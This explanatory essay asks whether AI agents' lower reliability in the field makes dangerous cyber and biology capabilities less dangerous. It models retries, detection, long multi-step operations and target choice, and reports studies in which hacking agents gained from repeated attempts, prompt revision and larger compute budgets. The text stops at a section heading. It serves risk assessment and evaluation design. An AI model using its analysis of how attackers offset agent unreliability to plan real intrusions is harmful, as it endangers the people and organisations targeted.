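# Does poor reliability in the field make dangerous AI agent capabilities less dangerous?

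## The question and the terms it turns on

Developers and government institutes often run dangerous-capability tests on a new AI model before its release. The tests measure whether the model can do something harmful, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a computer network or working out how to make a pathogen. Many of them now concern agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a software loop with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It acts, reads the result and acts again without a person choosing each step. Agents often do worse in real settings than in tests, and specialists disagree about how reassuring that is.

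In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The agent took over the whole network in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Nobody was defending the network, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

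The 3 in 10 came from an easy target, and the figure for a well-run company would presumably be lower. Whether an assessor can therefore rate the danger lower, and by how much, depends on what the score measured. An assessor here is anyone who has to judge whether a model is safe to release and with what safeguards.

### What a score measures

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By this definition, an impressive skill may not be dangerous, and the danger depends on who is using the model. A state laboratory with staff, materials and equipment may lack only one piece of know-how, while a novice with the same model may still lack nearly everything. CSIS therefore wants tests to record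 the actor, the obstacle the model removes, and the physical constraints and human help that remain. It also wants them to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what the actor could already do with other tools.

A test score is narrower than any of this, because it is the agent's success rate over several runs under conditions the testers set. In the AISI test, the agent had explicit instructions to attack, network access and a budget of 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which capped the computing effort in each run. The model was still making progress as it neared the cap, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have raised the score. A better model would also have raised it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month later a newer version of Mythos Preview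 completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. The score is also imprecise because ten runs is a small sample. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true rate.

Field reliability is how often an agent completes a task in real conditions rather than in a test. Friction is anything missing from the test that, in real conditions, makes the agent fail, slows it down or gets it noticed. A discount is the amount by which an assessor lowers an estimate of danger on the grounds that real conditions are harder than the test.

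Few tests measure the gap. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, claims in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's agents beat every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so it has a commercial interest in better tests. Slater also thinks that testers are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Both remarks can be true, because a test can be too easy to tell strong models apart and still not show how they would perform against a real company.

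### Kinds of friction

Friction can make an attempt less likely to succeed, more likely to be noticed, or more demanding of resources. Most kinds of friction have more than one of these effects, and an attacker would respond differently to each. More attempts can make up for a low success rate, but they also give defenders more chances to notice. Higher resource requirements stop only attackers who cannot meet them.

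| Friction | Effect on success | Effect on detection | Effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active defenders: people or systems that respond while an attack is under way | Lowers it, since they can cut off access midway | Raises it; this is their main effect | Raises it if the attacker must start again |
| Missing information about the target | Lowers it, since the agent has to guess | Raises it when the agent explores noisily | Raises it, since exploring uses tokens |
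| Irreversible mistakes | Lowers it; one error can end the attempt | Raises it when the error is visible to the target | Raises it when the attacker loses something scarce |
| Unclear success signals | Lowers it; the agent may stop early or pursue a dead end | Little direct effect | Raises it if a person has to check the work |
| Rate limits on requests or log-ins | Lowers it mainly when time is short | Raises it when blocked requests trigger an alert | Raises it, chiefly in time |
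| Cost of computing | Lowers it only when the budget runs out | None | Raises it directly |
| Physical work | Lowers it, since materials and technique can fail | Raises it when purchases leave records | Raises it, often by a great deal |

Missing information is easy to overlook because test designers deliberately supply what a task requires. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, writes self-contained tasks with clear instructions so that they are fair to agents and to the people whose times serve as the comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with an existing system. An intruder in an unfamiliar network, whether a person or an agent, lacks all of that.

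A target is resettable if someone can copy it or return it to its starting state. Irreversible mistakes matter less against such a target, because a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Test networks are designed to be resettable. An attacker can't reset a company's live network, but may be able to reset a copy of the software it runs.

A success signal, which some papers call a verifier, is feedback that tells the agent or its operator whether an attempt worked. Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, and the models are strongest on those tasks. METR's follow-up work found that agents' results drop substantially when the scoring considers the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),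 added more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. How much protection this weakness offers depends on the harm. An intruder usually knows at once whether a stolen password works, while someone running a propaganda campaign may wait months to learn whether it changed anyone's mind, and may never find out.

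Cost is a weaker barrier for some actors than for others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI services a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A hobbyist who needed that much could not afford it, but a state could.

Physical work is the friction that computing power reduces least. CSIS describes a 2026 project in which researchers used specialised AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. Generating more candidates would not have replaced the experts, computational filtering, DNA synthesis or extensive laboratory screening that the work required.

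### Reliability and peak ability

What an agent can do at its best is different from what it can do reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed time horizons, which make it possible to compare the two. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs agents on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended.

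The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and late that month METR estimated its 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. By these estimates, the model had an even chance of completing tasks that would take an expert nearly two working days, but it succeeded four times in five only on tasks of about an hour, roughly fourteen times shorter. Quoting only the longer figure would give a fair idea of how long a task the model can sometimes complete, but not of how reliably it works.

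METR warns against treating such numbers as precise. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, then put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that she does not take the figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. METR's tracker now carries a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

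Better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the curve has only two parameters and cannot fit the easy tasks and the hard tasks separately. One of the measure's main authors acknowledged this in a January note (METR, 2026) and recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted such a curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

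The method cannot measure higher levels of reliability. Extending the February curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds, but that number reflects the shape of the curve more than anything about the model. According to an estimate in the January note, a real measurement at 99% would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, and far less than 1% of all the tasks could be faulty.

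The per-attempt success rate is the chance that one run reaches its goal. It can be close to 0 or close to 1 on a particular target even when the average across many tasks is 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who tries again gains most on targets where the per-attempt rate is not close to either 0 or 1.

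### Three claims that need separate support

People who argue from poor field reliability to lower danger often run three claims together.

The first is that agents succeed less often in the field than in tests. For ordinary work the evidence is fairly good. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and the January note explains that tests a computer can grade tend to overstate ability because developers can train models on tasks like those. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar company data that real work is far messier than the benchmarks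 and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. His evidence concerns research tasks inside AI companies, not attacks. The OpenAI figures were much lower in March, at 23% and 13%, so a discount based on them would have been out of date by autumn.

The second claim is that harm falls in proportion to the chance of success. In the simplest account, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does. If field conditions halve the chance of success and change nothing else, they halve the harm. But attackers choose how often to try and whom to attack, and they may change both when they meet resistance, so the second claim can be false even if the first is true.

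The third claim is that an assessor may count on the reduction when deciding whether to release a model. This claim needs more support than the other two, because the assessor must have some measurement of the friction and a reason to think it will hold against the actors who matter for as long as they can use the model. A discount differs from an inability argument, the case that a model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous task. An assessor who applies a discount accepts that the model can do the task and relies on it failing often enough outside the test.

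### The two positions

Those who favour discounting test scores argue that a clean test is a poor guide to what happens in the field. Test networks lack the active defenders that real targets have, the instructions are clear, and a failed run has no consequences for the agent. In a real operation with many steps, any step can fail. On this view, an assessor who takes the score at face value overstates the danger, and may delay a useful model or keep it from the people who defend networks. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models, reports another argument from sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

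Their opponents reply that an average failure rate describes a user who tries once, alone, against a target someone else chose. A determined attacker needs only one success and can run the agent repeatedly, have a person correct its mistakes, and look for a company that hasn't installed its updates. Tests can also understate the danger, they add, because testers have limited budgets and models improve within months. They want assessors to treat a success in testing as proof that the task can be done, and to require evidence about the attacker's whole operation before lowering their estimate of the danger because the agent is unreliable.

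## How retries, detection and choice of target change the odds

An attacker can respond to an unreliable agent by trying more often or choosing other targets. The examples in this section use simple probability to show how much the unreliability still reduces the danger. Inputs without a named source are round numbers chosen for illustration, not estimates of any real attack.

### Independent retries

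Let p be the per-attempt success rate. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time in a test and friction cuts that to 6% in the field. An attacker who can run the agent 15 times in the field has just over a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as the chance of success on a single attempt in the test.

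That comparison is between 15 attempts in the field and one in the test. With 15 attempts in both, the agent would almost certainly succeed at least once without friction, and would have a 60% chance of doing so with it. Friction still helps the defender, but much less than the tenfold drop in p suggests. With 50 attempts, the chance of success in the field rises to 95%, and the difference nearly disappears.

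Retrying until one attempt succeeds costs more in the field, because the average number of attempts needed rises from 1.7 to 16.7. That average is 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A low price per attempt can offset the increase. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, calculates that a 95% chance of success takes 29 attempts at p = 0.10 and 149 at p = 0.02. If the less reliable system costs a tenth as much per attempt, it reaches 95% for about half the money.

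Deadlines also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt takes six hours and the attacker has a day, one copy of the agent gets four attempts and, at p = 0.06, a 22% chance of at least one success. Ten copies running in parallel get 40 attempts and a 92% chance, if they don't interfere with each other.

Retries also shrink the relative gap between the low and high ends of an uncertain success rate. The range for AISI's test is 7% to 65%, a ninefold difference on a single attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 52% at the low end and nearly 100% at the high end, about a twofold difference.

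All of this assumes the attacker can start over each time. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) allows only one attempt (k = 1) against a target that cannot be reset.

### Shared causes of failure

Suppose friction makes half of all targets impossible for the agent, perhaps because they lack the flaw it knows how to use, and leaves p = 0.12 on the other half. The average is still 0.06. Against a randomly chosen target, k attempts now succeed with probability

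0.5 × (1 − 0.88^k)

Fifteen attempts give 43% instead of 60%. Fifty give just under 50%, and no number of attempts takes the figure above that.

When p varies between targets, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where E means the average over targets. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k calculated with the average p. Easy targets tend to succumb in the first few attempts, so further attempts go mostly to hard ones. However many attempts are made, the chance of success cannot exceed the share of targets for which p is above zero.

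*CUA-SWE* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 game tasks. The model solved 38% on the first attempt, 59% within two and 62% within three. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 76% within three. It solved ten tasks on every attempt and eleven on none. The sample is small, but METR's much larger collection has a similar pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Fithian and a co-author that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent.

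Solving nearly every problem can take far more attempts than the average success rate implies. Bay and Yearick examined logs in which Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, attempted competition mathematics problems 10,000 times each. Its average success rate was 27%. If every problem had been equally hard, 13 attempts at each would have been enough to solve 98% of them. In the logs, the model had solved 98% after all 10,000 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes this kind of slow improvement to problems that a model has almost no chance of solving in a single attempt.

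*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives flattening curves both from a mix of easy and hard problems and from correlated attempts, so a flattening curve does not by itself show that one failure makes the next more likely. Bay and Yearick could separate the two explanations for one small model on 500 mathematics problems because the logs covered five independent sessions. Once they allowed for each problem's difficulty, almost no correlation remained. If attack agents behave the same way, which nobody has established, the simple formula works for a single target as long as p is the rate for that target rather than an average over many.

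An assessor will rarely know whether a target is impossible or just very hard. Ten failures in ten runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. Suppose the "impossible" half of the targets really has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt. Fifteen attempts on one of these targets would almost always fail, but 10,000 attempts on each would succeed at least once on about 63% of them. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves that a finite number of runs cannot establish a ceiling without further assumptions. Any ceiling also applies only to a fixed procedure, which an attacker can change by switching models, adding a tool or asking an expert for help.

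### Knowing which attempt worked

Retrying helps only an attacker who can tell which attempt succeeded. An attacker who has to pick one of 15 results at random has the same 6% chance of success as with a single run.

Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts can improve accuracy, up to a point. In the logs of the 500 mathematics problems, at least one of the model's 256 attempts was correct on 88% of problems. The most common answer was correct on only 45%, compared with about 27% for a single attempt, and most of that gain came within the first 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick show that on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts make the vote more likely to choose that answer.

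An imperfect check for success is less useful when success is rare. If a check recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly passes 1% of failures, about 99% of the results it passes are real when the success rate p is 0.60, 85% when p is 0.06, and 48% when p is 0.01. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through the last case. Friction can therefore leave an attacker with more false leads as well as fewer successes. This matters most when following up a false lead is expensive, as it would be in a laboratory.

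### Detection

Suppose each attempt ends in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability p, a defender detects it and stops the attacker for good with probability d, or neither happens and the attacker tries again. Let S be the chance of eventual success. The attacker either succeeds now or, with probability 1 − p − d, is back at the start with the same chance S. So

S = p + (1 − p − d)S

and therefore

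S = p / (p + d)

The table applies the formula to an agent with p = 0.05, and then to the same agent after friction has cut p tenfold.

| Chance of being stopped on each attempt (d) | Eventual success, p = 0.05 | Eventual success, p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 83% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 1% |

A tenfold cut in p reduces the chance of eventual success by a factor of 2.5 when detection is rare and by a factor of about nine when detection is likely. The attacker in the bottom row averages fewer than two attempts, so retrying can do little to make up for unreliability.

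Friction can also raise d. If p falls from 0.05 to 0.025 while d rises from 0.05 to 0.10, eventual success drops from 50% to 20%. An attacker who works more slowly and quietly may be able to lower d again.

Speed matters because detecting an attack doesn't immediately stop it. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* models a race between the harm and the defender's response. In its example, harm takes 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10, with both times random. A defender who could respond instantly on detection would prevent the harm 83% of the time. A 30-second delay before the response takes effect cuts that to 46%. With the same delay, friction that doubled the attack's average time would raise prevention to 67%. Slowing an agent down can therefore protect a target even when the agent would eventually succeed.

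The formula for S treats detection as final, but a well-funded attacker may return after a defender removes them. *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) models an organisation whose computers repeatedly fall to an attacker and recover. For a single isolated computer, the paper's equations imply that the share of time under the attacker's control settles at a / (a + r), where a is the rate of break-ins and r the rate of recovery. If a break-in takes 20 weeks of trying on average and recovery takes one week, the attacker controls the computer about 5% of the time but has a 93% chance of breaking in at least once during a year. Such an attacker would probably succeed if they only needed to copy a single file, but would do badly if they needed a lasting presence.

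### Long chains

Many operations require a series of steps, and reliability matters more as the series grows. If each step succeeds with probability q and any failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing n steps is q^n. With a 96.3% success rate per step, the chance of completing 32 steps is about 30%, close to AISI's 3 in 10, although AISI did not measure a rate per step. If friction lowers the success rate of each step by five percentage points, the chance of finishing falls to about 5%.

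If the agent can retry each failed step once, and the retry is independent of the first try, a step fails only when both tries fail. The probability of that is 0.087 × 0.087, or about 0.8%. The agent then completes all 32 steps 78% of the time. Retrying adds little work, because the agent repeats fewer than three steps on average. An attacker who instead restarted the whole operation after each failure would need 28 attempts to have a 78% chance of success.

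The benefit depends on what happens when a step fails. The table also covers a retry that works only half the time, perhaps because the agent tends to repeat its mistake, and a defender who ends the operation after one in five failed steps.

| Conditions | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No friction, no retries | 96.3% | 30% |
| Friction, no retries | 91.3% | 5% |
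| Friction, one independent retry | 99.2% | 78% |
| Friction, one retry that works half the time | 95.7% | 24% |
| Friction, one independent retry, defender stops one failure in five | 97.7% | 47% |

If the agent could retry steps, friction would lower its completion rate from 96% to 78%. That is a much smaller proportional drop than the fall from 30% to 5% without retries.

It therefore matters how well agents recover from mistakes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results fitted fairly well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long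 tasks consist of many steps which must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Ord later abandoned the constant failure rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that failure becomes less likely as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao disputes the inference because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same decline. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and half carry 10%. After an hour, almost every run still going is on an easy task, so the average failure rate has fallen even though the rate on each task hasn't changed.

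Zhao then used METR's repeated runs to look for a falling failure rate within tasks and found no clear sign of one in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising rate, under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. It remains unclear whether the simple product q^n underestimates or overestimates the chance that a long operation succeeds.

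Multiplying the success rates of each step also treats every step as either a success or a failure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds risk estimates partly from the chance of success at each stage of an attack, notes that this misses partial success. Reconnaissance may be good enough for the attack to continue but poor enough to make a later stage more likely to fail, and the success rate for reconnaissance would not reflect that effect.

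### Many targets

An attacker who will accept any victim can spread attempts over many targets instead of repeating them on one. With N targets and one attempt at each, the expected number of victims is N × p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one victim is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Friction that lowers p reduces the expected number of victims proportionally, but it barely changes the chance of at least one victim if N × p stays large.

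| Targets | Expected victims, p = 0.60 | Expected victims, p = 0.06 | At least one victim, p = 0.60 | At least one victim, p = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 60% | 6% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60 | almost certain | almost certain |

For a crime such as fraud, where total harm grows roughly with the number of victims, the tenfold reduction in risk still applies in full as long as the attacker doesn't add targets. If a single success is enough to cause the harm, as with the release of a self-spreading program, the reduction has disappeared by the time the attacker reaches 1,000 targets.

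The odds also change when targets share a weakness. Suppose all 1,000 targets run the same software, and the agent has a 6% chance of breaking it and so reaching all of them. The expected number of victims is still 60, but there is a 94% chance of no victims and a 6% chance of 1,000. An assessor who looked only at the expected number would miss how severe the worst case is.

Attackers can also look for weak targets. Suppose an agent succeeds 1% of the time against 900 targets and 51% of the time against another 100, for an average of 6%. An attacker who picks 100 targets at random can expect 6 victims, while one who can identify the weak group can expect 51. Choosing targets well offsets most of the friction without improving the agent. In some recorded cases, attackers moved on from targets that resisted them.

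Yang and colleagues contrast attackers who choose the easiest target with well-resourced groups that pursue one organisation. An attacker who needs a particular ministry's files gains nothing from breaking into a badly defended company unless it offers a way into the ministry. But persistence still matters. In Yang and colleagues' model, an organisation's risk always rises with the length of the attack and falls with spending on prevention and response. These results come from the model, not from measurements of real campaigns.

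### When a discount survives

The table below shows how much of the original cut in the per-attempt rate, from 0.60 to 0.06, remains under different conditions. A factor of 10 means that all of the cut remains, and a factor of 1 means that none of it does.

| Condition | Success without friction | Success with friction | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one target | 60% | 6% | 10 |
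| 15 independent attempts | almost 100% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50 independent attempts | almost 100% | 95% | 1.05 |
| Unlimited attempts, 1% chance of being stopped each time | 98% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Unlimited attempts, 30% chance of being stopped each time | 67% | 17% | 4 |
| Unlimited attempts, friction makes half of targets impossible | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Many attempts, no success signal, one result picked at random | 60% | 6% | 10 |
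| One attempt at each of 1,000 targets, any victim will do | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 |

Poor reliability can still make a capability less dangerous when the attacker gets few attempts, when detection is likely and has serious consequences for the attacker, when the same obstacle defeats repeated attempts, when the attacker can't tell whether an attempt worked, or when only one target will do. The need to hit one particular target is the weakest of these protections on its own, because an attacker who can reset or copy the target can keep trying. It has to be combined with a limit on attempts or a real chance that the attacker will be stopped. When the same obstacle causes repeated failures, it protects the targets that the attacker's method can't defeat only while the attacker keeps using that method.

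## Experiments that give agents more attempts and larger budgets

The retry formula is only as accurate as the success rates used in it, and researchers have measured some of these for hacking agents. Wei and colleagues at Princeton, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine tested how much an attacker with very little money could improve a weak agent. AISI later gave much stronger models far more compute than testers usually allow. In both studies, the agents did considerably better than a single attempt on a small budget would suggest, although nobody was defending the targets.

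### Why hacking rewards persistence

Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits repeated attempts unusually well. Success is usually obvious, because it means gaining access or recovering hidden information. The target can often be reset between attempts. The possible rewards can also justify a large computing bill. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* puts ransomware takings alone at over $1 billion a year.

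The experiment used capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. A program checks the answer, so the success signal is perfect. The puzzles came from three collections. InterCode CTF has 100 from a high-school competition, NYU CTF has 200 from a university competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. Wei and colleagues dropped ten broken puzzles from InterCode CTF and split the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

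The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available coding model. The imagined attacker rented an H100, a chip used in AI data centres, for eight hours at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not consult an expert or a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the model's own work and from learning whether each answer was right.

### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues tried five methods. The table shows how many of the 36 InterCode test puzzles the agent left unsolved, on average, before and after each method.

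| Method | What the attacker does | Unsolved before | Unsolved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts again from scratch after each failure | 15.1 | 7.0 after ten attempts |
| Longer runs | Allows more rounds of action and feedback in each attempt | 18.7 with 10 rounds | 15.1 with 30 rounds |
| Prompt revision | Has the model study each failure and add advice to its next instructions | 16.2 | 6.7 after ten attempts |
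| Self-training | Trains the model further on its own successful runs | 16.2 | 16.8 after five passes through the data |
| Workflow redesign | Has the model rewrite the program that organises its work | 16.2 | 13.2 after two rounds of redesign |

The same default agent left 15.1 puzzles unsolved in one tally and 16.2 in another, so differences of about one puzzle may be noise.

With 20 rounds per attempt, the default agent solved 58% of the test puzzles on a single try. The best method within the budget improved on that by more than 40%, to over 81%. Plain repetition did almost as well, reaching about 81% after ten attempts. The simple retry formula predicts that two attempts would be enough, but it took ten because the puzzles varied in difficulty.

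Prompt revision did best, even though the budget covered at most 15 attempts with revision, compared with 33 without it. After each failure, the model read a record of the failed run and wrote down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt began with that advice. An agent that simply starts again has no memory of what went wrong and can repeat the same mistake, whereas revision takes one extra call to the model and steers the agent towards something new.

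Revision had only a small lead, however. After five attempts, it left 8.0 puzzles unsolved, compared with 8.9 for plain repetition. After ten, 6.7 and 7.0 remained. Wei and colleagues credit revision with reducing badly formatted output and runs that hit the round limit, but plain repetition reduced both by about as much. The result supports the claim that attackers have cheap alternatives to plain repetition more strongly than the claim that revision is much more dangerous.

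Longer runs helped until the agent got stuck. In one example, it repeated the same output from the fifth round until the 60-round limit. Wei and colleagues report that self-training for five passes on just 33 successful runs improved performance on the test puzzles, although the number of unsolved puzzles rose slightly. Ten passes made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

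The 40% figure comes from the easiest of the three collections. In a typical single run, the agent solved fewer than 3 of Cybench's 40 puzzles and about 6 of NYU CTF's 200. Repeated attempts raised both scores, but the agent was much further from a full score than on the easiest collection.

These scores are now out of date. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the Cybench challenges it attempted when given ten tries at each, about double the 35.9% that Sonnet 3.7 solved with ten tries about six months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one try than Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did with ten, so switching to the newer model helped more than nine extra attempts. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's collection of narrow cyber tasks, even with a small token budget, so retries now matter mainly on harder tasks.

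Of the seven earlier studies and developer reports that Wei and colleagues compare, five gave agents between 3 and 30 attempts, but none tried prompt revision, self-training or workflow redesign. Wei and colleagues recommend that assessors, at a minimum, keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and show that they did.

### Targets that remember failures

Wei and colleagues call a target "stateful" if it retains the effects of earlier attempts and "non-stateful" if it can be reset. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, because each failure changes what the attacker can do next.

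An attacker can repeat attempts and revise the prompt against a resettable target, but if the target remembers earlier attempts, they have to do most of their preparation on practice material, by training the model or redesigning its workflow. In the experiment, two rounds of workflow redesign raised the share of puzzles solved on a single try from 55% to 63%, well short of the 81% that the unimproved agent reached with ten tries.

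But no puzzle in the experiment locked the agent out, logged its failures or changed in response to them. To represent a target that reacts this way, Wei and colleagues gave the agent one attempt at each of the same puzzles. Within that attempt, the agent could issue as many clumsy commands as the round limit allowed without alerting anyone.

This substitute is too generous to the attacker if a real target would react partway through the attempt, and too strict if the attacker could wait for a lock to expire, try another account or look for another way in. The practice puzzles also came from the same competition as the test puzzles. A real attacker would have to study the target and build a replica, and an agent tuned on a poor replica might gain nothing.

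### Larger budgets for stronger models

An attacker can also let each attempt run longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study published in June, examined this with 12 models and seven benchmarks. The team ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added earlier AISI results from two cyber benchmarks, one with ten models and the other with five.

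The budgets were between ten and a thousand times larger than typical defaults. Each run on the five main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million tokens, and runs on the cyber tests could use 50 or 100 million. When a run exceeded the amount of text a model can handle at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a run ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

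On the main benchmarks, each model did five runs per task in which it was told whether each answer was right and five in which it was told only that its answer had been saved. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The gains from larger budgets are measured from a starting budget at the top of the range that other testers normally use.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested budgets, in tokens | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
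|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale | 12.7 | 15.7 |

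Larger budgets produced only small gains on the two software benchmarks partly because testers already allow large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. The averages also don't show the large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

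All ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones, the simulated company network from AISI's Mythos test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular in March 2026, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

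Feedback made a clear statistical difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. The gains without feedback are also overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Someone with no way to check the answers would therefore gain less than the table shows. How much feedback matters for hacking is unknown, because the agent was told in every cyber run when it had succeeded.

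### Longer runs or more of them

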